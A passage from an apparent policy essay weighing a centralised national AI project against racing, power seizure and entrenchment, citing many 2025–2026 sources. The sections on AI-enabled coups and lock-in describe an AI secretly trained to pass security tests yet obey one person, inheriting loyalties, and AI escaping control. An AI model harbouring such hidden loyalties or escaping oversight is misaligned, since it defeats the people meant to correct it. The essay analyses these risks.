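| Racing inside the United States | Ends, because the state absorbs the leading laboratories | Falls, perhaps only slightly | They consider only races between states |
| Racing with China | Intense, and the United States must win | Uncertain, but probably more intense | Leads to theft, sabotage or war |
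| Total resources | Both governments spend enormous amounts on winning | Pooled chips speed up the work, bureaucracy slows it down | Resources move from civilian uses to the race |
| Safety research | A large effort inside the project | Fewer independent experts to check the work | Less time and money for control, and little outside scrutiny |

A single project would mainly reduce racing between domestic developers, though teams inside it could still compete with each other. Forethought also points out that regulation could restrain several competing companies. A rule requiring every company to run the same tests before training a larger model would remove much of the advantage of skipping them, without state ownership.

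Competition can also make companies safer. They publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and they have a reason to examine each other's products. Researchers at Amazon found the flaw in Claude Fable 5's safeguards, although Amazon invests in Anthropic and so is not purely a rival. A single project could hire people to attack its own models, but those people would have to report bad news to their own employer.

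A good argument for a single project, unrelated to racing, is that each extra project is another chance for somebody to build an AI that nobody can control. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 41%. With one project it would be 10%, as long as the merger didn't make the project more dangerous. However, a single project would depend on whichever approach to safety its managers preferred. Five laboratories could try different approaches and learn from each other's failures, if those weren't catastrophic.

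Pooling resources could give the United States a much larger lead. The three biggest data centres that Epoch lists together have 2.7 times as much power for computers as the largest alone. Forethought argues that speeding up in this way could reduce racing, because a country that is far ahead can slow down later, when the work becomes most dangerous, without losing its lead.

That only helps if the leaders slow down. If they had created the project to beat China, they would find it politically hard to stop just as it was about to succeed. China might also respond by merging its own companies or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Forethought concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the power it would give to whoever ran it, but considers this very uncertain.

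China's party-state could merge the country's leading AI developers more easily than Washington could merge its own. A merger would probably end the rivalry that makes Chinese companies release products so quickly. It might also end the publication of their best models, which would make a dangerous model easier to switch off. But an American president who learned of the merger would almost certainly see it as proof that China was racing, and would come under great pressure to merge American developers too.

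### Why winning might be dangerous too

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that these two beliefs, which underlie the case for racing, imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

An AI that gave the United States such an advantage would have to be able to defeat China's nuclear deterrent. A Chinese government that expected this would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might hold back if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no one to race against. It might also fail to notice the project, though a project that size would be hard to hide. Or it might expect to win the race itself, in which case the two countries would be so close that neither would have time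 for safety work.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. A country gains a decisive advantage only if its AI improves very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But sudden improvement leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI. The third danger is that whoever controls the AI could overpower everyone else in their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

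The paper illustrates this with made-up payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0. (The paper's table swaps these last two numbers, which would make holding back the better choice even against a country that races.) Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 1/9, so a government should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too. This is why the paper argues that inspections would not have to be perfect.

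The result depends on how much leaders think they could gain by winning. If a country that raced alone got 12 instead of 2, it would do better to race even if it were certain that the other was holding back. Donald Trump seems to see the prize this way. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that in November 2026 he repeated his slogan to reporters as "whoever wins SI wins" (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which rivals race however large the shared catastrophe might be, because coming second is so bad for them that they see no value in waiting.

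Inspection may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman hope. They cite research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology, and when the technology is not yet part of everyday life. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need enormous data centres and nobody would be using its AI yet. But companies now train their most powerful models at the same kind of sites that serve their paying customers. An inspector could count the chips in a building and still not know whether they were training an AI office assistant or a system able to defeat an army. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

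### Whether China is racing

The case for an American project usually assumes that China is racing to build AGI, or soon will be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to speed up one's own AI development to reach AGI before others. A racing country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors.

There is some evidence that China is racing. Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and Huawei's Eric Xu has urged developers to speed up. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or just "general-purpose AI". Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan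 AI incident channel*. (VOA is the American government's international broadcaster.)

Kyle Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI, and other evidence also suggests that China is not racing to build it. A government in a hurry would have avoided the chatbot delay of 2023. Chinese companies also publish their best models for Americans to download, and a country that expected AGI to decide the next war would be unlikely to allow this for long.

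China's purchases of chips are harder to interpret. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that the United States will license for sale to China, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering very few and trying to build their own instead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that he thinks Chinese companies are "probably many years behind". A government racing to reach AGI next year would presumably buy every chip it could get, but one preparing for a contest that might last twenty years could sensibly accept slower progress now so that no foreign supplier could cut it off later.

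Chinese companies are certainly racing, mostly to beat each other and catch up with the Americans. The evidence that the party-state is racing to AGI is much weaker. A secret government project is possible, but it would need chips that China is short of.

American policy fits the definition of racing better. Trump has rejected most new safety rules, and on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent abroad. But the government also forced Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, so it doesn't always put speed first. If China's leaders are not racing yet, an American crash programme might persuade them to start.

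### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

The sabotage proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is meant to restrain countries that don't trust each other. Its name, "mutual assured AI malfunction", comes from the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might begin with spying and secret cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and if those failed, they could attack power plants or data centres. Since every country would know this, the threat should deter them all from trying.

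A single national project would be easier to deter in this way, because a rival would have fewer places to attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that the same concentration makes the project more fragile.

Deterrence depends on each side knowing which actions would provoke an attack and being able to see them in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers readers to critical responses by Michael Mazarr and by David Abecassis of MIRI. The title of Abecassis's response mentions the changes the plan would need "to meet conditions for deterrence". Nuclear weapons make the provocation clear, and a country can wait until missiles have been launched and still retaliate from its submarines. Waiting until a rival has superintelligence may be fatal, since the rival might be able to prevent any retaliation. A country would have to attack while the AI was still in training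 and looked much like any other.

This is the most serious objection to the proposal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably know less. Its government might act too late if it waited for certainty, but could start a war over an ordinary product if it acted on suspicion. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

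The threat could also encourage countries to hide their training runs or divide them among many small sites. That would make sabotage harder, but it would also make it harder for the country's own government to switch the AI off.

### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, which could reduce racing without merging developers into one project. If every developer slows down, none falls behind the others. Chinese critics object to the plan because it would preserve the current ranking.

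A fairer plan would have to offer China something. The United States could relax its limits on chips in return for inspections, or both governments could share the benefits of a joint project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the second idea, though mostly as unfinished work that the organisation doesn't plan to continue. The United States instead tightened its chip limits three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, which must have strengthened the suspicion that Americans want China to slow down without slowing down themselves.

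The calls continued on 22 November, when Alexandr Wang published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, was one of the three people who proposed deterrence by sabotage. He wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than them in every field, and that AI researchers would have to leave their "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

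The Trump administration wants neither. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States "must stay ahead", Frudd reports. He argued that Chinese models were behind AI attacks and that the best defence was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not to rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

### The American and Chinese incident channel

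On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the US government calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

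The two leaders described their aims differently. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Xi as saying AI must always remain "under human control". Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed China's position was the same. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said three days after the summit that Beijing was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

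Experts VOA interviewed disagree about what the channel should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim of something like the Hugging Face break-in had been Chinese, Washington would probably have had to report it on Triolo's view, but might not have on Chan's.

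Triolo also says that each government would first need a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. China already has one for cybersecurity, but the American federal government still relies largely on voluntary reporting. A channel also wouldn't help when nobody has a warning to send, as in the week after the Hugging Face attack.

A working channel could still make racing a little less likely. A government that honestly reported its accidents would give the other side some reason to believe its promises, and in a trust dilemma even modest confidence can be enough to keep a side from racing. But an incident report also shows how capable a model is. If Beijing learned that an American AI had broken into a well-defended network, it might conclude it was further behind than it had thought and tell its companies to hurry. This is the problem with information in the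 racing model. Officials could reduce the problem by reporting how a model escaped and how to stop it, while leaving out what else it could do.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

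Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second commitment does not cover smaller actions. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's official account was more general. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

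Even a detailed version of this agreement would do little about racing, because it concerns how armies use AI rather than how quickly anyone builds it. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Trump also announced that he and Xi would introduce "joint guardrails", which goes further than his position in September, but he gave few details.

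By early December, no one seemed to have publicly announced that the incident channel was operating. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

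## Misuse and entrenchment under centralised control

Even if a state gathered its frontier AI into one project and kept it under perfect control, the people in charge could still cause a catastrophe by using it against everyone else. This misuse could lead to entrenchment, where a group's hold on power becomes so secure that nobody can remove the group or correct its mistakes. Being able to switch off the AI would offer little protection, because only the people it served could order the shutdown.

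### What one guarded project could prevent

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to attack the weights, including bribing staff and tampering with equipment on its way to the data centre. It also describes five levels of security, of which the lowest should stop an amateur and the highest should stop most attempts by the most capable states, even when they make the theft a top priority. Nevo and colleagues thought the highest level was out of reach at the time.

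The state's security agencies would help a centralised project from the start. It could vet its staff as strictly as a nuclear weapons laboratory does, keep its most sensitive computers off the internet, and guard two or three sites instead of fifty. It would presumably also stop publishing model weights.

But governments lose secrets too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and others used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A single project would be a more valuable target than any of the companies it replaced.

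Centralisation could also reduce the number of people able to cause mass harm. Suppose 10,000 people can use an AI that could help design a biological weapon, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of trying to do so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries that year is about 9.5%. If a centralised project limits access to 100 people who are each as likely to try, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

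But those hundred people would probably include some who run the country's police and army, or who report to people who do. They are unlikely to want to release a plague, but they could use AI in ways that no lone terrorist could, and the calculation leaves this out.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

Seizing power usually takes many helpers, and some of them may refuse. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His army marched without him, and he went to prison. Two years later in Moscow, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

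Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought, that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power without the help of soldiers and officials, even in an established democracy. This might start with decisions unrelated to a coup, such as an army buying drones that need fewer soldiers or a ministry replacing clerks with AI because it is cheaper. Each decision may be sensible, but it leaves fewer people who could refuse an illegal order.

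Somebody has to decide whose orders the AI follows. If AI systems do police work and obey whoever holds an office, a president could have a loyal police force without persuading any human officers to cooperate. The head of an AI project might also secretly train a model to pass every security test but obey him once it was running military robots. If that model helped build the next one, it might pass on the loyalty, and the engineers might never know.

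A few people could also keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan a campaign, break into computers, design weapons and write propaganda better than anyone trying to stop them. They might seize power without armed force. For example, a president could postpone an election and ignore a court order to hold it, while AI systems kept running the ministries and watching the streets.

In China the party already has a monopoly on power, so part of the danger is that one leader could stop depending on the rest of the party. He needs generals, security chiefs and provincial officials to carry out his orders. If AI did their work and obeyed only him, his colleagues would have much less power to restrain or remove him.

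The table lists some of the safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose, alongside the likely effect of having only one developer, owned by the state.

| Safeguard | What it is for | With a single state project |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against misusing AI, built into the systems | Stops an AI from helping anyone seize power | The state writes the rules and checks that it follows them |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Finds an AI that secretly serves somebody | Auditors need the state's permission to look |
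| Sharing frontier AI with several groups | Prevents a few people from having exclusive access | Possible, if the law gives courts and legislators access |
| Buying AI for critical systems from several suppliers | Limits the damage one disloyal model can do | Impossible, as there is only one supplier |

Merging AI developers into one state project reduces the number of people who might use their position as head of a developer to attempt a coup, but it also removes the rivals most able to notice and resist an attempt. If five companies have similar AI and the head of one tries to seize power, the government can ask the other four for help. If the state owns the only project and the plotter runs it, nobody else has an AI as good.

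### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tried to remove two limits that Anthropic had put on its AI model Claude. Anthropic did not want the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work.

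When the two sides failed to agree on a $200 million contract, the administration ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Urwin (2026) calls this unprecedented for an American company.

The Pentagon would not accept limits imposed by a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The democratic argument for this is that Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how the army fights, and did not elect Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. A commander would also be right to worry that a supplier might object halfway through an operation.

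Anthropic has argued that current AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Its objection to surveillance is based on what the law already allows. Governments can lawfully collect a lot of information about people that they have never had enough staff to read. An AI could read all of it, so limiting its use to "all lawful purposes" would permit far more surveillance than was possible when legislators wrote the laws. A government can also change the law, or get its own lawyers to interpret it in its favour.

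Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic on 26 March. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that a company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. MeriTalk reports that on 27 August she gave a final judgment for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law grounds.

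Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports that the judge accepted that courts should defer to the government on national security. But she found that officials had acted to retaliate against a critic and had no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage its model. Fortune (2026) quotes her finding that they wanted to make "a public example" of the company.

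After the judgment, the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He may have meant a separate designation, made under another law, that Anthropic is challenging in a different court.

The US government punished Anthropic for refusing to let its AI be used without limits to spy on citizens and decide whom to shoot. Those are two of the jobs in which human refusal matters most, although none of this shows that anyone in Washington was planning a coup. Anthropic could refuse because it was independent and could sue. In a centralised project, the engineers would work for the state, and one who objected could do little more than resign.

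### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Chinese police forces have been buying AI for years, so economists can test whether it helps a government stay in control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) gathered reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news articles. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

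Local police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an area usually centred on one city, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Purchases of surveillance cameras rose by about 0.43. Something else, such as a growing local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from the local weather and from unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate of 0.20 then rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

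Measuring whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused unrest. The economists instead asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in places that already had more AI. In a simplified form, their estimate is

effect of the weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

where *A* is how far a prefecture's stock of police AI is above average, in standard deviations. In an average prefecture, a one-unit rise in weather-driven pressure raises unrest by 0.92. In a prefecture one standard deviation above average, it raises unrest by 0.69, which is a quarter less. Where police had combined the AI with more cameras, the same step cut the effect by more than half.

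The figure of a quarter is fairly uncertain, since it narrowly misses statistical significance in two of the paper's four versions of the analysis. However, AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies bought made no clear difference, which suggests that the police systems themselves mattered, not just having a modern local government. Censorship makes news reports an imperfect record of unrest, but Beraja and colleagues argue that censors have generally left local unrest alone and that protests, demands and threats all showed similar patterns.

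Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small, measurable example of what Davidson and colleagues fear. A patrol officer may choose not to report a neighbour he recognises in a crowd, and that discretion is lost when a camera system replaces him.

The purchases helped the companies too. Within two years of its first contract from a police force in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (48.6%) than it otherwise would have, many of them for ordinary businesses. Such companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting. The Chinese state can therefore strengthen its AI industry by spending on repression, and the industry then sells the state better tools.

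Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main source of China's political stability. They measured fairly small local events, and a government can prevent a demonstration outside a factory without being any safer from a split among its leaders.

### How rule could become permanent

Even a dictator who has crushed all protest needs people to work and pay taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need has done as much as elections, and possibly more, to make states serve their citizens. Governments educated children partly because they wanted skilled workers and capable soldiers. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan did this, and two generations later educated citizens helped bring about democracy.

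If AI did most of the work, a government could tax the companies that owned it and no longer depend on taxing its citizens' wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil, where rulers need less from the public and can use the oil revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. AI could make rulers even less dependent on people, because it could also replace the soldiers that an oil state still needs.

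China's protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022 are a recent example of what people can achieve while the state needs them. Crowds gathered in several cities, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests were probably only one reason, since the restrictions were also hurting the economy and local governments were struggling to pay for tests and staff. A government with automated factories and guards might have kept the restrictions for another year.

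The economist Bryan Caplan thinks totalitarian governments haven't lasted mainly because their rulers die. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he points out that both the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal soon after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors no longer wanted to rule the same way. Some leaders also lost faith after seeing that freer countries were richer. Caplan worried about technology that could keep a leader alive longer or identify disloyal successors, and about a world government that would leave no freer country for comparison. His personal guess was a 5% chance that a worldwide totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last another thousand.

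AI could replace the successor. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how an institution run by AI could keep the same goals for millions of years. Ordinary institutions change because people die, forget and disagree about what the founders meant. An AI could store a precise record of the founders' aims and run many copies of itself that checked each other for changes. If a new question came up in three hundred years, the institution could consult a copy of the original AI.

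This is what they mean by lock-in, an extreme form of entrenchment. It would require AI that reliably does what its owners want, which nobody yet knows how to ensure, and the absence of any rival strong enough to interfere. They claim only that lock-in would be possible. A ruler might also lock in something good, such as a ban on torture.

Permanent rule is dangerous because rulers make mistakes that their successors may need to correct. In 1958 Mao began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain that villages needed, and tens of millions of people starved. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him. The party retreated from the most harmful policies in the early 1960s, but Deng Xiaoping could dismantle the collective farms and open the economy only after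 Mao died in 1976. Deng could not have made these reforms if an AI that preserved Mao's aims had been in charge and controlled the army.

### When the state keeps control only on paper

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, is mainly about how people could slowly lose their ability to influence the economy, culture and the state without a coup, or even a ruler who wanted one. The paper argues that this could happen even if every AI did roughly as it was told.

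In their account, governments adopt AI because it is cheaper and because they fear falling behind other countries. A minister asks an AI which law to propose. Another AI drafts the law, a third explains it to legislators, and a fourth helps judges apply it. People still vote, and the minister still signs, but hardly anyone can follow the reasoning well enough to object. If legislators set up an inquiry, its staff will need AI to understand the documents.

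This is a form of what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control. State ownership offers little protection against it, since officials would be the ones handing over the decisions. A party leader could own every data centre in the country, with the power to close them all, and still routinely approve recommendations he didn't understand.

Kulveit and colleagues also think that using the state to solve the economic problem could make the political one worse. The obvious remedy for job losses to AI, taxing AI and sharing the money, would make citizens depend on the state for their income while the state depended on them for very little. The government could then reduce a critic's payments as easily as it now revokes a licence.

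They propose several remedies:

- measuring how many important decisions AI makes, and how complicated laws become
- requiring people to oversee critical decisions
- taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation
- giving citizens AI representatives that argue for their interests

They admit that nobody has a convincing plan. A country that kept people in charge might fall behind one that didn't, so they expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary unless countries coordinate.

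The argument assumes that AI keeps improving for a long time while people lose their place in society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption as common in scenarios of gradual disempowerment, and criticises two of them, including this one. Millions of angry people without work might well interrupt progress by striking, attacking data centres or electing a government that banned AI. They would have to act early, though, because strikes and riots would achieve much less if AI had already replaced most police and workers.

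### States that are too strong or too weak

A weak state can endanger liberty as well as a powerful one. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between the fear of violence and the fear of repression, as *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) summarises it. The state must be strong enough to keep order, and society must be strong enough to restrain the state. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) use this idea to argue that AI could upset the balance by leaving the state either too weak or too powerful.

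AI could give a government unprecedented means of surveillance and control. But if AI's abilities spread quickly to everyone else, the state might become unable to govern. Bullock and colleagues examine both dangers in the decisions of individual officials, the structure of government departments and democratic politics as a whole. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions that maintain meaningful human oversight, and rules that can adapt. In a separate article, *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock warns that criminals may outmanoeuvre a government that adopts AI too slowly, while one that moves too fast could introduce surveillance before it has any safeguards.

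*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI models to estimate how powerful state and society had been in several countries over time, and whether each country was in the "corridor" where the two are balanced. It estimated that China left the corridor after 1949 as the state came to dominate, while the United States stayed inside it. These estimates are weak evidence because they are a language model's judgements and largely repeat the account in Acemoglu and Robinson's book. If they are roughly right, China has more to fear from AI that strengthens the state, which a centralised project could produce. The United States could leave the corridor if either the state or society became too powerful.

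### Private power

Leaving AI to companies would not prevent a few people from gaining too much power. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) objects that "a few people at very few companies" are deciding whether to build AGI, and calls this "self-evidently undemocratic". It doubts that a company's board can represent everyone the technology will affect. OpenAI's board could not even control its own company in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within five days.

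Economists have similar concerns. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that people who control AGI could gain enough economic power to undermine democratic institutions. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks those institutions. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

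The head of a company could also take most of the steps in a coup. He could train secret loyalties into a model that the army later bought, or keep the best version for himself. He might be harder to watch than a minister, because companies have trade secrets and legislators can't summon companies to explain every product.

A company head who plots to seize power has no army or police force, and the government can arrest him if it discovers the plot in time. Nobody in the country has similar power over a government that controls both the army and the best AI. A centralised project therefore removes one of the few checks on private power, a separate and stronger state, and leaves no check in its place unless courts and legislators can see what the project is doing and stop it.

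The danger also depends on how far AI companies are already merging with the state. If a government relies on one company for its weapons, intelligence work and tax collection, it may not matter much whether the state or private investors own that company.

### How much safety would be worth the risk

Suppose a centralised project makes loss of control less likely but a seizure of power more likely. It reduces the total expected harm only if the cut in the first risk is large enough:

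needed cut = rise in the risk of seizure × (average harm of a seizure ÷ average harm of a loss of control)

The average harm from a loss of control or a seizure of power depends on how bad each outcome is and how often people could recover from it. For example, a permanent loss of control might score 100 for harm, permanent rule by whoever seized power 60, and a temporary version of either 5. If half of all losses of control were permanent, their average harm would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5, or 52.5. If a fifth of seizures of power were permanent, their average harm would be 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 5, or 16.

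If the project raised the risk of a seizure of power by three percentage points, it would have to lower the risk of losing control by the number of points shown in the table to offset this.

| Share of losses of control that are permanent | If 20% of seizures are permanent | If 80% of seizures are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 10.1 |

Nobody knows the true numbers, but changing only the chances of recovery makes the answer vary by a factor of eleven. If the risk of losing control started at 10%, the project could be worthwhile in three of the four cases. In the fourth, even removing the whole risk would not quite be enough to make it worthwhile.

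The results also depend on the scores. Some people would consider a permanent tyranny worse than extinction. If its score were 120 instead of 60, the figure in the top right would rise from 2.8 to 5.5. Someone who thought most rulers would use AI to make everyone healthy and rich might score such a regime at 20, and would accept centralisation for a much smaller gain in safety.

In China a single party already rules without competitive elections, so a centralised project might not raise the chance of a new seizure of power very much. It could mainly make existing rule harder to end, which would move China from the middle column of the table towards the right-hand one. A project in the United States could both raise the chance of a seizure of power and make the resulting rule harder to end.

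The two risks may also rise together. A ruler who has replaced his soldiers and officials with AI has fewer people who could notice if the AI stops obeying him or help him shut it down. Suppose one in five of those who seized power this way later lost control of the AI. The three-point rise in seizures would then add another 0.6 points to the risk of losing control, which the project would also have to offset.
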